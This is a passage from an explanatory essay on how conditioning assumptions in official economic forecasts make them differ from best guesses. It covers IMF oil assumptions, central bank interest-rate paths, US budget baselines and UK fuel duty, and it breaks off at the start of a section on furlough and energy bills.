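# How Conditioning Assumptions in Baseline Scenarios Distort Official Risk Forecasts

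## What a baseline assumes and how it differs from a best guess

Central banks, budget offices and international agencies publish forecasts of inflation, growth, public debt and other variables, which governments and firms use to plan. Most of these forecasts depend on conditioning assumptions, which are inputs that forecasters fix before running their models. They may assume, for example, that oil will cost what traders now pay for later delivery, or that tax law will stay the same. The forecasters need not believe these assumptions. When they don't, the figure they publish differs from the one they expect, and a reader who sees only the published figure cannot tell by how much. The complaint that official forecasts misrepresent risk starts from this difference.

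The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes a full forecast for the world economy every April and October, ran into the problem in 2026. War broke out in the Middle East on February 28 and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. The April *World Economic Outlook* (IMF, 2026) assumed that the disruption would fade by mid-2026 and forecast world growth of 3.1% and inflation of 4.4% for the year. Its oil price assumption came from futures prices on March 10, which implied an average of about $82 a barrel.

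The Fund published on April 14, when oil cost close to $100. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then its chief economist, told reporters that the assumption of a short war was still relevant, but that each day without a settlement took the world further from it. In the IMF (2026) transcript, he places the world "somewhere in between the reference scenario and the adverse scenario". He wrote in his foreword to the IMF (2026) report that the staff had anchored the adverse scenario, which had growth of 2.5% and inflation of 5.4%, to market conditions near the end of March. So the main forecast was based on markets from five weeks before publication, and the adverse scenario on markets from about two weeks before.

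The Fund disclosed all of this and called its projection a "reference forecast" instead of a "baseline", as it had a year earlier when new US tariffs were upsetting its assumptions (IMF, 2025). But it still used 3.1% as the headline figure.

### The terms

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at the Bank's invitation. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) treats the distinction between conditional and unconditional forecasts as crucial. A conditional forecast, which many institutions call a projection, describes what will happen if named assumptions hold, and the forecaster may think those assumptions are false. An unconditional forecast, or best guess, is what the forecaster expects after weighing every way the assumptions could turn out.

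A scenario is a forecast conditional on any chosen set of assumptions, with or without a stated probability. A baseline is the scenario that an institution presents as its main or reference case. The outturn is what actually happened.

In these terms the IMF's 3.1% was a baseline, whatever the Fund called it, and it came with adverse and severe scenarios. The Fund wrote that both became more likely as the fighting went on, but it gave neither a probability, so outsiders cannot work out its best guess. To illustrate the possible size of the gap between the baseline and the best guess, suppose that "somewhere in between" meant even odds on the reference and adverse cases and no chance of the severe one. The best guess would then have been growth of 2.8% and inflation of 4.9%.

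A forecaster who fixes a variable at a value they think too low knows something that the published number leaves out. This differs from leaving out an event on which they have no view. A commentary in the South African news outlet Daily Maverick nonetheless calls the distinction between a scenario and a forecast "meaningless and distracting". It correctly notes that all economic forecasts depend on assumptions about interest rates, energy prices and politics, and argues that forecasters who insist they have published a scenario are only shedding responsibility for their errors. The worry about responsibility is a better point, since a forecaster can always blame a miss on the assumptions. It is one reason why economists try to separate wrong assumptions from wrong models after the event.

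### The gap between the two

Let y be the quantity to forecast, such as inflation, and x the variable that the forecaster fixes, such as the change in energy prices. Write x* for the value chosen. The baseline is the expected value of y if x takes that value:

baseline = E[y | x = x*]

The best guess takes the expected value of y for each possible x and averages these, weighting each by its probability p(x):

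best guess = Σ p(x) · E[y | x]

If the relation between the two variables is a straight line, so that E[y | x] = a + bx, the baseline comes to a + bx* and the best guess to a + bE[x]. Subtract one from the other:

best guess − baseline = b(E[x] − x*)

The gap between the baseline and the best guess is the sensitivity of the outcome to the assumed variable, multiplied by the difference between the variable's expected and assumed values. A slightly skewed assumption about an important variable can therefore distort the forecast more than an implausible assumption about one that barely affects the outcome. When forecasters fix several variables at once, a linear model has one such term for each, and the terms may add up or cancel.

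Suppose a forecaster believes that each 10% rise in energy prices adds 0.3 percentage points to inflation. The baseline holds energy prices flat and gives inflation of 2.0%. The forecaster privately sees three possibilities.

| Energy prices | Probability | Inflation in that case | Probability × inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Up 40% | 30% | 3.2% | 0.96 |
| Down 10% | 20% | 1.7% | 0.34 |
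| Weighted average: up 10% | | | 2.30 |

The expected rise in energy prices is 10% (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 40 − 0.2 × 10), so the best guess for inflation is 2.3%. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.03 points for each 1% rise, multiplied by a distance of 10, is 0.3 points.

Flat prices are the most likely case, so a forecaster who reports the most likely outcome rather than the average of all outcomes could honestly publish 2.0%. The Bank of England's forecasts are of this kind. Bernanke describes them as modal, meaning that they show the most likely value. A baseline can therefore rest on the most likely assumption and still be lower than the forecaster's average expectation, as long as the less likely outcomes are mostly higher.

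The straight line is a simplification. Suppose a 40% rise in energy prices sets off a round of wage claims and adds 2.0 points to inflation instead of 1.2. The best guess rises to 2.54%, but a baseline that assumes the expected 10% rise in energy prices still gives only 2.3%. The IMF's economists allowed for this kind of amplification in their adverse scenario, which combines more expensive oil with higher inflation expectations and tighter credit. The sensitivity b also depends on why the variable moves. Expensive oil does more damage to growth when the cause is a closed strait than when it is a booming world economy, and a forecaster who fixes only the price has not specified the cause.

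### Why institutions condition at all

If people want to know what will happen, why not publish the best guess?

One reason for using a baseline is neutrality towards the government of the day. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the US Congress with budget estimates, projects taxes and spending on the assumption that current law generally stays in place. A best guess would require it to predict which laws Congress will pass, and so take a public position on politics. The office also has little choice, because most of the rules for its baseline are set by law, as CBO explains. CBO describes the baseline as its best estimate of what would happen if existing laws generally remained in force, but the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *The Better Budget Process Initiative* quotes the office as writing that it "is not intended to provide a forecast of future outcomes".

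The IMF is in a similar position with its member governments. At its Annual Meetings in autumn 2024, it presented an outlook that assumed continuity in US policy. GZERO Media's *The World Economic Outlook is rosy … on the surface at least* quotes an analyst who said everyone in the corridors was talking about Donald Trump. The Fund had few obvious alternatives other than publishing odds on the US election.

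Inflation depends on the interest rate that central banks set, so their forecasts must include an assumption about it, as Goodhart (2009) points out in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*. A best guess would reveal what the rate-setters expect to do, and people might take that as a promise. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, gives this as the appeal of assuming a constant rate or the path that financial markets expect. But the bank may then publish a forecast based on a path it does not believe in, as the Bank of England did with its recession forecast of November 2022.

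Conditioning assumptions are also easier to produce than a best guess. Forecasters can look up a futures price without having to debate it. A best guess needs a probability for every combination of assumptions, and five variables with three possible values each make 243 combinations. The IMF assembles its forecast from separate projections for individual countries, so its economists also need one oil price and one set of exchange rates that all of them can use. In April 2026 they said they had dropped the usual baseline because it was difficult to put together a consistent set of assumptions in real time.

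Fixed conventions also make forecasts comparable over time. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (1997) assumed that inflation-adjusted exchange rates would stay at their average for March 1–18, that governments would maintain their established policies, and that oil would average $19.69 a barrel. The October edition of *World Economic Outlook* (2026) states its assumptions in almost the same words, with the dates changed to July 31–August 28 and the oil price to $95.74. A reader who compares successive forecasts can at least be sure that the forecasters haven't changed how they choose assumptions.

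The best reason, to my mind a reader's as much as a forecaster's, is that only conditional forecasts show what a policy would do.

Bernanke points out that choosing between policies means comparing the likely results of each, which takes one conditional forecast per policy. *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (Antolín-Díaz, Rubio-Ramirez and Petrella, 2018) likewise lists the comparison of alternative monetary and fiscal policies first among the common uses of the method. A best guess works poorly for this because it already contains the forecaster's view of what policymakers will do. If a bill would cost $100 billion and has a 60% chance of passing, a best guess of the deficit already includes $60 billion of that cost, so the bill would seem to add only $40 billion. CBO (2026) can use its baseline as a benchmark for proposed legislation because the baseline leaves out the expected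 cost of bills that haven't passed. A more realistic forecast that included it would be less useful to Congress for that purpose.

Conditional forecasts are easier to produce and compare, and they are useful for analysing policy, but none of this is a reason to withhold a best guess as well. The only reasons against publishing both are neutrality and the fear of making a commitment.

### How an assumption becomes an expectation

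The process has three steps, and nobody need say anything false at any of them.

A baseline starts to differ from a best guess when forecasters fix an assumption by convention. In April 2026 the IMF's staff treated all trade policies in force at the end of March as permanent, including US tariffs that the government had presented as temporary. They were following a forecasting rule rather than expressing a view about tariffs. IMF staff accurately describe their assumptions as "working hypotheses rather than forecasts" (IMF 2025).

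News coverage can then leave the assumption out of the headline. By October 2026 the Fund had gone back to the word "baseline". ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the 3.1% growth figure in its first paragraph and the assumption that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March in its fifteenth. By contrast, Lawder (2026) opened an April story for Reuters with the news that the world might already be drifting towards the adverse scenario. But Gourinchas had said so at a press conference, which made the condition itself news.

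Finally, people use the baseline figure for planning. Demographers have argued about this for decades, because a population projection is only the arithmetic result of chosen birth, death and migration rates. *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts* points out that a projection is correct by definition unless someone has miscalculated, yet its users need a forecast and use it as one. In the energy example, a finance ministry that treats the 2.0% baseline as a forecast and has $100 billion of inflation-linked benefits will set aside $300 million too little on average.

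It is an open question whether any of this makes official forecasts less accurate. The formula cannot answer it, because it measures how far apart two forecasts are, not how far either is from the outturn. A best guess depends on the quality of the probabilities behind it, and a forecaster with poor judgement about energy prices may do better to use futures prices.

Even if the probabilities are exactly right, which forecast is more accurate depends on how errors are measured. In the energy example, the baseline is exactly right half the time and misses by 0.42 points on average, while the best guess is never exactly right and misses by 0.54. Forecasters often square the misses before averaging them so that large errors count for more. By that measure the best guess is more accurate, with an average of 0.36 against 0.45 for the baseline. Over many such forecasts, the baseline would also be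 too low by 0.3 points on average, while the best guess would be neither too high nor too low on average.

The evidence from real forecasts is also mixed. The Bank of England conditions its forecasts on the market's interest-rate path, which Coroneo found has been a poor predictor of the rate the Bank later set. The Bank's inflation forecasts nevertheless beat common statistical benchmarks and did about as well as those of professional forecasters. The IMF's assumption of April 2026 fared badly. Its reference forecast had oil averaging $82 a barrel over the year, but by October the Fund expected about $96, close to the $100 of its adverse scenario. Its inflation forecast had risen from 4.4% to 4.7%, but its growth forecast was unchanged at 3.1% because a boom in artificial intelligence had offset the damage from higher energy prices.

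## Assumptions about the central bank's own interest rate

Central banks don't control oil prices or taxes, so they have to assume values for them, as any other forecaster would. Assuming a value for the policy rate, the short-term interest rate a central bank sets, is stranger because the committee that will choose the rate uses the inflation forecast to decide. The Bank of England forecasts three years ahead, and its Monetary Policy Committee meets eight times a year, so each forecast covers about 24 decisions the committee has not yet made.

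### The options

The simplest assumption is that the rate stays at its current level. Most central banks started with it, according to Goodhart, a former member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. His 2009 article compares this assumption with a path taken from market prices and a path chosen by a central bank's policy committee. Most of the arguments were already in his 2005 draft.

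A constant interest rate is easy to explain, but often nobody expects rates to stay constant. In 2004, for example, the US Federal Reserve was signalling that it would raise rates at a "measured" pace. A central bank that signals rate rises while assuming a constant rate in its forecasts contradicts itself. The assumption also becomes unworkable over long periods. If inflation rises while the policy rate stays fixed, the real cost of borrowing falls, which adds to demand and pushes inflation up further. Bank of England staff had to add a rule for changing the rate whenever they ran simulations much beyond two years.

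Goodhart nonetheless saw a virtue in assuming a constant rate: a committee that does so can't count on later increases to bring inflation back to target, so it has to act as soon as the forecast is too high. He blamed the inflation of earlier decades mainly on central banks that did too little, too late. The Swiss National Bank adopted the constant-rate assumption in 1999 and was still using it when *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2013) listed the practices of a dozen central banks.

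The market path is the future course of the policy rate implied by the current prices of bonds and interest-rate contracts. The Bank of England gave it priority over the constant rate in August 2004, and the European Central Bank (ECB) switched to it in June 2006. Goodhart wrote that one could see the British move as "a brilliant compromise", since market prices ought to be credible and using them doesn't commit the Bank's rate-setting committee to anything. But he also called the exercise incestuous, because traders try to guess what the committee will do and the committee then sets rates using a forecast based on their guess.

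A central bank can also publish the interest rate path that its own policymakers expect and build the rest of the forecast on it. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand has done so since 1997, Norway's Norges Bank since 2005 and Sweden's Riksbank since 2007. This brings the forecast much closer to a best guess. But New Zealand's path shows how rates might have to move for inflation to return to the middle of the target range, so the inflation forecast ends up near the target almost by construction, and bad news about inflation appears as a higher rate path instead.

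The Bank of Canada's staff also work out an interest-rate path, but the bank releases it only after five years. The Governing Council, which sets the rate, publishes its outlook for growth and inflation without a path. In *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy*, a staff paper from the bank, Witmer and Jain (2026) suggest that council members may be able to agree on an outlook because they don't have to agree on a path. But without the path, outsiders can't tell how much of the expected fall or rise in inflation depends on the bank changing its rate.

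The Federal Reserve has no committee path either. Since January 2012 it has published a "dot plot", in which each participant in its rate-setting meetings anonymously marks where the rate should be over the next few years. Bernanke explains that participants assume the policy they consider appropriate, which may differ from the policy they expect. A participant who wants a rate of 3% but expects the committee to choose 4% marks 3%. The median dot and the median inflation forecast may also come from different people, so the two may not form a coherent forecast. Bernanke still thinks the median dot can serve as a forecast of the rate, as long as it is close to the committee's consensus on the best policy.

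The table follows Witmer and Jain's survey of May 2026, except for Switzerland, where it follows Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld.

| Central bank | Rate assumption | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Market path | The path, plus a second forecast with a constant rate |
| ECB | Market path | A short description of the path |
| Swiss National Bank | Constant rate (as of 2013) | The current rate |
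| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Own path | A single path |
| Norges Bank | Own path | A single path |
| Riksbank | Own path | A path with a range around it |
| Bank of Canada | Staff's own path | Nothing for five years |
| Federal Reserve | Each participant's view of appropriate policy | Anonymous dots and their median |

### What is wrong with the market path

Bernanke has four objections to the market path. The most obvious is that the committee may disagree with the path, in which case the forecast assumes a policy that the committee does not intend to follow. Even if the committee agrees with the path beforehand, a decision that surprises traders can make it out of date.

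The economist Michael Woodford, whom Goodhart quotes at length, took this argument further. Suppose a forecast that assumes the market path for interest rates shows inflation above target in two years. If the committee changes only this month's rate and takes the rest of the path as given, it will need an extreme move, because one month's rate has little effect on inflation two years away. If it means to shift the whole path, it should base its forecast on the path it intends. Goodhart replied that markets usually anticipate decisions well enough to keep the problem small, though he thought it needed watching.

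The prices are also old, because Bank of England staff average them over a period from four weeks to about one week before the policy meeting. The committee can shorten the period when markets are moving fast, but by the time of Bernanke's review it had done so only twice, in August 2007 and November 2022.

Market prices also reflect more than expectations, because investors may demand extra yield for the risk of holding long-term bonds, or accept a lower yield in return for safety when they fear a disaster. In *The MPC's forecasts and the yield curve*, a speech he gave as a deputy governor of the Bank, Broadbent (2015) offered some evidence that this matters. Changes in American three-month yields explained 12% of the variation in British ones, but the figure was 35% for one-year rates starting three years ahead. Such a strong link at longer horizons would be surprising if British yields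 reflected only expected British policy, unless the shocks that the two countries share last much longer than the shocks specific to each.

Bernanke also notes that, leaving premiums aside, a market price reflects the average of what traders think possible, whereas the Bank forecasts the most likely outcome. If traders see a 70% chance that the rate stays at 4% and a 30% chance that it falls to 2%, the market path will be 3.4%, a rate that none of them expects. A forecast of the most likely inflation rate should use 4%.

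In quiet times, these faults probably shift the rate path by a few tenths of a percentage point. When the committee and the market openly disagree, the gap between them can be much larger, as it was in the autumn of 2022.

### The forecast of November 2022

In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Bond prices collapsed, and traders came to expect steep increases in the policy rate. The Bank of England shortened the period over which it averaged market rates for its forecast, but the resulting path still reached 5.25% by mid-2023, according to Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*, compared with the 3% the committee had just set.

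The Bank's main forecast, which assumed the market path for interest rates, projected a long recession. Its most likely figure for inflation at the end of 2025 was 0.02%, with about a 40% chance that prices would be falling. The alternative forecast, which held the rate at 3%, put inflation at 0.84% and projected a much shallower recession. Andrew Bailey, the Governor, pointed this out at the press conference and told a reporter that the committee's best view of the right rate was closer to the constant path than to the market's. Bernanke concludes that the projected recession resulted in large part from a market path that was probably higher than the committee expected.

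The critics of the market path have a good case on the size of the distortion. A gap of up to 2.25 percentage points between two rate assumptions moved the inflation forecast by 0.8 percentage points and turned a mild recession in the forecast into a long one. The committee did what it could to explain this, but the explanation reached only people who followed the press conference or read past the main forecast.

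The Bank raised its rate to 5.25% in August 2023, about where traders had expected it to go, so the market path was a better guess than the committee's own view. The predicted long recession did not happen, and inflation at the end of 2025 was above 3%. The constant-rate forecast came closer on both inflation and growth, even though its assumption about rates was worse.

### An inflation miss as a signal

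The market path is less misleading to experts, who compare the inflation forecast with the 2% target that the committee is responsible for meeting. If a forecast based on the market path shows inflation still above 2% after two or three years, the path must be too low to meet the target, and traders should expect higher rates. If it shows inflation below 2%, they should expect lower rates. Bernanke writes that the committee has traditionally used such deviations from 2% to signal its disagreement with the market without naming a rate.

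Governors sometimes say publicly that the market path for interest rates is wrong. In February 2024, investingLive quoted Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey as saying that inflation would be above target for much of the next three years if the Bank followed the market path. Traders then expected about a percentage point of cuts that year, so he was telling them that they expected too many cuts.

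The signal depends on inflation returning to target on a predictable schedule. Bernanke thinks it has become less useful because shocks to the economy have been larger and the committee has more often published forecasts in which inflation approaches the target slowly. If forecast inflation is 2.3% after two years, the market path may be too low, or the committee may accept a slower return to target.

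Broadbent had already shown that the two-year inflation forecast is not enough to identify a rate path. He ran the Bank's model from a starting point with inflation two percentage points above target and output 1% below the economy's capacity. One imaginary committee raised the rate by two points at once and caused a recession. Another raised it slightly and relied mainly on the weak economy to lower inflation, while a third moved it up and down almost at random. In all three cases, inflation was back at target after two years.

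He also compared the Bank's two-year inflation forecasts with the votes that committee members cast over the next three months. The forecasts explained only 8% of the variation in votes, and none of it once he controlled for a survey measure of economic growth. This test is a little unfair to the traders, who use the forecasts to judge whether rates will rise by more than the market path, not whether rates will rise at all. If the market already expects an increase, an inflation forecast of exactly 2% is consistent with a vote to raise rates.

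The signal was misleading in November 2022. The Bank forecast inflation of almost zero if rates followed the market path, which implied that they should stay well below it. The Governor said much the same, yet the Bank raised rates about as far as the market had expected. Even the constant-rate forecast was below target, which, read literally, implied that rates should not rise any further. Part of the explanation is that both forecasts showed the most likely outcome, and the committee saw considerable risks of higher inflation in those years.

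### Does the assumption affect accuracy?

The best evidence that the choice of rate path hardly matters comes from Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, two economists at Germany's central bank. They compared two versions of the forecasts that the Bank of England and the Central Bank of Brazil each published, one assuming a constant rate and one assuming the market path. Since the same people made both versions at the same time, any difference in accuracy should come almost entirely from the rate assumption.

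Their British sample runs from 2000 to 2010 and has 36 forecasts at horizons of up to a year and 32 at two years. The Bank published no rate path of its own, so they estimated one by measuring how far market expectations moved around each rate decision and adding these surprises to the market path that the Bank had used. This probably makes the Bank look more accurate than it was, because some of the surprises were reactions to events that happened after the forecast. The table gives the typical size of the errors (the root mean squared error) in percentage points.

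| Rate assumption | Policy rate, 1 year | Policy rate, 2 years | Inflation, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years | Growth, 1 year | Growth, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.54 | 2.43 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 2.21 | 2.92 |
| Market path | 1.46 | 2.40 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 2.24 | 2.95 |
| Estimated own path | 1.37 | 2.34 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 2.26 | 2.95 |

The estimated own path is the best predictor of the policy rate, as theory suggests, but it makes the inflation forecast no better and the growth forecast slightly worse. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld also adjusted the constant and market paths for whether they included the latest rate decision. They then compared the resulting five versions in pairs at nine horizons, which required 90 tests for each variable. None of the differences for inflation was statistically significant. Three of the differences for growth were significant, fewer than the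 four or five that chance alone would produce at the 5% threshold they used. Two of those three favoured the assumption that should have been worse.

Brazil's inflation was far more volatile, but the result was similar. Forecasts five quarters ahead had an average squared error of 15.8 with the market path and 17.6 with a constant rate, or typical misses of about 4.0 and 4.2 percentage points. With only 42 forecasts, this difference could easily be due to chance.

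There may be no effect, or there may be too few forecasts to detect one. The two authors concede that their tests have little power, but they argue that if ten years of data can't reveal a difference, it can't matter much in practice. That conclusion seems premature because two-year forecasts made every quarter overlap. Eleven years contain only about five separate two-year periods, and the financial crisis dominates one or two of them.

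The effect of a wrong rate assumption is also small compared with other sources of forecast error. Judging by the November 2022 figures, a rate path one percentage point too high lowers forecast inflation three years ahead by roughly 0.4 points. If an unrelated error of that size were added to the typical two-year miss of 0.94 points, the typical miss would rise only to about 1.02. No test could reliably detect that change with 32 overlapping forecasts. Weak effects and small samples are therefore a single explanation, because weaker effects take more forecasts to detect.

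Another reason better rate assumptions may not improve inflation forecasts is that errors in the rate assumption partly cancel errors in the rest of the forecast. When a central bank raises rates by more than expected, it is usually because inflation has turned out higher than expected. A forecaster who knew the future rate but not the shock behind it would forecast lower inflation and miss by more, as happened with the two forecasts of November 2022.

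Bernanke replies that the study is dated and could not test a path that the Bank had actually chosen. His stronger objection is that accuracy is not necessarily the issue, because a published forecast should represent the views on which policymakers act. The study is good evidence that the market path does not make the Bank's forecasts much less accurate on average, but it does not show whether readers in November 2022 got a fair picture of what the committee expected.

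### How far ahead anyone can forecast the rate

Goodhart and Lim (2011), in *Interest Rate Forecasts*, tested how useful a central bank's forecasts of its own rate are, using 28 that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand made between 2000 and 2006. They also tested British market paths from 1992 to 2004. One of their tests measures how much of the quarter-to-quarter change in the rate the forecast explains.

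| Quarters ahead | New Zealand's own path | British market path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 51% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% (wrong direction) | 15% |
| 4 | 7% (wrong direction) | 5% |

The New Zealand forecasts were very good for the coming quarter but gave no useful information about later changes. The people who set the rate could not predict it much further ahead than traders could.

Goodhart and Lim also found that the forecasts were too low while rates were rising and too high while rates were falling. These errors almost cancel over a full cycle, so ordinary tests on the whole period miss the bias. It still matters to someone with a loan to refinance, because in both phases the forecasts understate how far rates will move.

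Newer evidence from Canada supports this. Witmer and Jain examined the Bank of Canada's staff projections from 2000 to 2019 and concluded that rate forecasts contain little information beyond the next quarter or two. The projections were persistently too high, and even the average rate they implied for the following two years was often far from the actual average. Witmer and Jain add, citing a 2016 speech by Jerome Powell, that the Federal Reserve's dots have also predicted rates poorly.

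Central banks can't predict their own policy rate decisions because they move the rate to absorb shocks. If they do this well, inflation stays fairly close to target and the rate ends up at a level nobody forecast. Broadbent similarly said that although the committee sets interest rates, the economy ultimately determines them.

In British data from 1992 to 2004, the path implied by government bonds was more accurate than a constant rate up to about a year ahead and less accurate after that. In his 2005 draft, Goodhart therefore suggested a hybrid that uses the market path for two or three quarters and then switches to a constant rate or a simple rule. This would be a modest improvement at best, since Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld's later sample shows almost no difference between the market path and a constant rate at two years.

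### Should the committee publish its own path?

Witmer and Jain worry that publishing an interest rate path agreed by policymakers would make it look more certain than it is, because many people would not realise that it depends on how the economy develops. They also fear that the public would pay more attention to the path than to the inflation target. Goodhart went further and argued that if a committee's predictions beyond a few quarters are only noise, publishing them misleads people into thinking they contain information. Robinson reports in *BOE Neutral Rate Path Transparency Splits Views* that most members of the Bank of England's committee were also against publishing such a path.

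These are good reasons to be modest about a path, but they also apply to the alternatives. A market path or a constant rate is no more reliable two years out than a committee's own forecast. The Bank of England already publishes the market path in a table. Keeping the path secret, as the Bank of Canada does, does not reduce the uncertainty, and it hides one of the forecast's main inputs.

The practical difficulty of agreeing on a path is more serious. Goodhart thought a committee would find it far harder to agree on a two-year path than on a single decision, because the range of sensible choices widens so quickly. Agreement is possible, however, as in Sweden, where the Riksbank's board looks for a path that a majority can support. Bernanke suggests that members of the Bank of England's committee could instead submit individual forecasts, and the Bank could use the median in its projection.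 He left this for the Bank to consider later, partly because the median might not represent the committee's collective view and partly because the committee may sometimes prefer to give no guidance.

A range around the path would deal with much of the worry about precision. The Riksbank publishes one, and Norges Bank did until the pandemic. Witmer and Jain suggest publishing only the average rate expected over two years. This would discourage people from treating each quarter's figure as a plan, though their evidence shows that the average can be badly wrong too.

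On balance, a committee that can agree on a path for its interest rate should publish it, with a wide range. This would be more candid, though there is no good evidence that it would make the inflation forecast more accurate. With a published path, the Bank of England would not have had to lead in November 2022 with a recession forecast that depended on interest rates its Governor thought too high. The drawback is that mortgage borrowers would have seen an official path nearer to 3% than to 5.25%, the level the rate reached nine months later.

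## Assuming that governments do what they have announced

Central banks could publish their own plans for interest rates, but elected governments decide taxes and public spending. Central banks and budget offices therefore usually assume that the government will follow existing law or carry out the policies it has announced.

In the United States this is a legal duty. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (2025), a letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, names two acts, from 1974 and 1985, that prescribe the assumptions behind the agency's baseline. In Britain, the *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official budget forecasts, says that legislation restricts those forecasts to current government policy. When ministers announce an ambition, the OBR asks the Treasury whether it is firm policy. If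 it isn't, the OBR lists it as a risk and leaves it out of the central forecast. The October 2026 forecast leaves out the planned National Care Service, for example, although an outside estimate puts the cost of reforming social care at £3.5 billion to £17 billion a year.

The rule keeps forecasters out of politics and keeps the cost of political decisions visible. If the OBR predicted that ministers would cancel a planned tax rise, cancelling it would appear to cost nothing, which would make it easier to do.

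Neither country follows the rule in every case. Congress has written exceptions into CBO's "current-law" baseline. The 1985 act requires CBO to assume that most large benefit programmes will continue after their legal expiry dates, but that most temporary tax cuts will end on schedule. CBO must also assume that the government will pay Social Security pensions in full after the pension trust fund runs out, even though the law would not then allow full payment.

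### Expiring tax cuts in the United States

In 2017 Congress cut income taxes for most households, but only until the end of 2025. In its January 2025 baseline, CBO therefore assumed that taxes would rise in 2026. Few people in Washington expected this, since Republicans had promised to extend the cuts and controlled the White House and Congress. They extended them in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on July 4, 2025.

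CBO (2025) estimated that the act would add $3,394 billion to deficits between 2025 and 2034, compared with a baseline in which the tax cuts expire. It also estimated that the act would reduce deficits by $366 billion relative to a "current policy" baseline, in which the tax cuts continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reported that CBO had produced a similar pair of estimates for the Senate's version of the bill in June, the second at the Republicans' request.

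| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Tax cuts expire in the baseline | Tax cuts continue in the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, June 2025 | +$3.3 trillion | −$0.5 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| Act as passed, July 2025 | +$3.4 trillion | −$0.4 trillion | $3.8 trillion |

A bill's official cost, or score, is the deficit with the bill minus the deficit in the baseline. Both methods give the same deficit with the bill in force but subtract different baseline deficits. The "current policy" baseline included the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 act, an adjustment that CBO (2025) attributes to the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee. This raised the baseline deficit by $3.8 trillion and so lowered the bill's official cost by the same amount.

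The choice of baseline had legal consequences. Republicans were using a procedure that allows the Senate to pass a budget bill by a simple majority, as long as the bill does not add to deficits after the period it covers. The tax section could also add no more than $1.5 trillion within that period. In the letter to Merkley, CBO wrote that the tax section would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits relative to CBO's usual baseline and would keep adding to them after 2034. Relative to the Senate's baseline, the same section reduced deficits by $0.3 trillion and added nothing later. Republicans could make the tax cuts permanent by simple majority only if they used the Senate's baseline.

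The "current policy" baseline was clearly the better forecast, because taxes did not go up. But it was a poor basis for measuring the act's cost, because Congress could have let the tax cuts lapse and collected the money. In 2017 Congress had made the cuts temporary partly to keep their official cost down, so the 2017 score left out the cost of the later years. If the 2025 score also leaves it out, no official score will ever include it.

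The Senate's method also treated old and new tax cuts differently. The act's score includes the cost of its new temporary tax breaks only until they expire. Making them permanent would add $858 billion, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, and would bring the total cost, including interest, to about $5 trillion. A future Congress could put these tax breaks into its baseline and extend them at no apparent cost.

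Current law is a reliable guide only to the cost of changing it. Under a 2010 act, new laws that add to deficits trigger automatic spending cuts. The cuts equal the average annual cost of those laws over five or ten years, whichever is larger (CBO, 2025). For laws passed in 2025, the White House (2026) put the five- and ten-year averages at $529 billion and $444 billion. Before any cuts took effect, Congress passed another law that reset both figures to zero.

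### Fuel duty in the United Kingdom

British fuel duty is a tax of 52.95 pence on each litre of petrol or diesel. It raises about £24 billion a year, or 1.9% of government revenue, according to the OBR's *Fuel duties*. Official policy is that the rate rises every year with the retail price index, a measure of inflation. No government has raised it in line with the index since 2011, and in 2022 ministers cut it by 5 pence as a temporary measure.

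The government keeps postponing the end of the temporary cut. In November 2025 it promised to keep the lower rate until September 2026 and to resume annual increases in April 2027 (Business Motoring, *Autumn Budget 2025*, 2025). It later extended the cut to January 2027. In the Budget of October 28, 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, extended it again, to July, citing the effect of the war in the Middle East on fuel prices. Lyon (2026), in *Budget 2026*, notes that diesel was still close to its record of 200 pence a litre.

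The OBR has to assume that the government will keep to the new date. Its October forecast therefore shows fuel duty rising 14% on July 1, 2027, from 52.95 to 60.59 pence. Forecast revenue from the duty grows from £23.9 billion in 2026–27 to £26.6 billion two years later, even though drivers are switching to electric cars. The OBR points out that governments have now delayed the end of the 5 pence cut five times.

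It puts the cumulative cost of the freezes and the cut at £139 billion between 2010–11 and 2027–28, compared with the stated policy of annual increases. Successive governments chose not to collect that revenue. The OBR's forecast errors are much smaller, because each new forecast included the freezes that ministers had already announced.

Borrowing in 2029–30 would be £4.3 billion higher than in the current forecast if the duty stayed frozen until then. The government has promised that revenue will cover day-to-day spending in that year, and the OBR expects it to meet this target with £15 billion to spare. More than a quarter of that margin comes from a tax rise that governments have repeatedly cancelled.

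The effect on the odds is much smaller. The OBR estimates that the government has a 56% chance of meeting the target with a margin of £15 billion, and would have a 60% chance with a margin of about £25 billion. Each extra £1 billion therefore raises the chance by about 0.4 percentage points, so losing £4.3 billion to a continued freeze would lower it from 56% to about 54%. That sum matters politically when the margin is £15 billion, but it is small compared with the OBR's typical error three years ahead, which has been £34 billion since 2010.

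### Furlough and energy bills

The Bank of England takes its assumptions about taxes and spending from the OBR, so it also has to assume that announced policy will hold. Twice in recent years this has made its forecasts look much gloomier than they otherwise would have.

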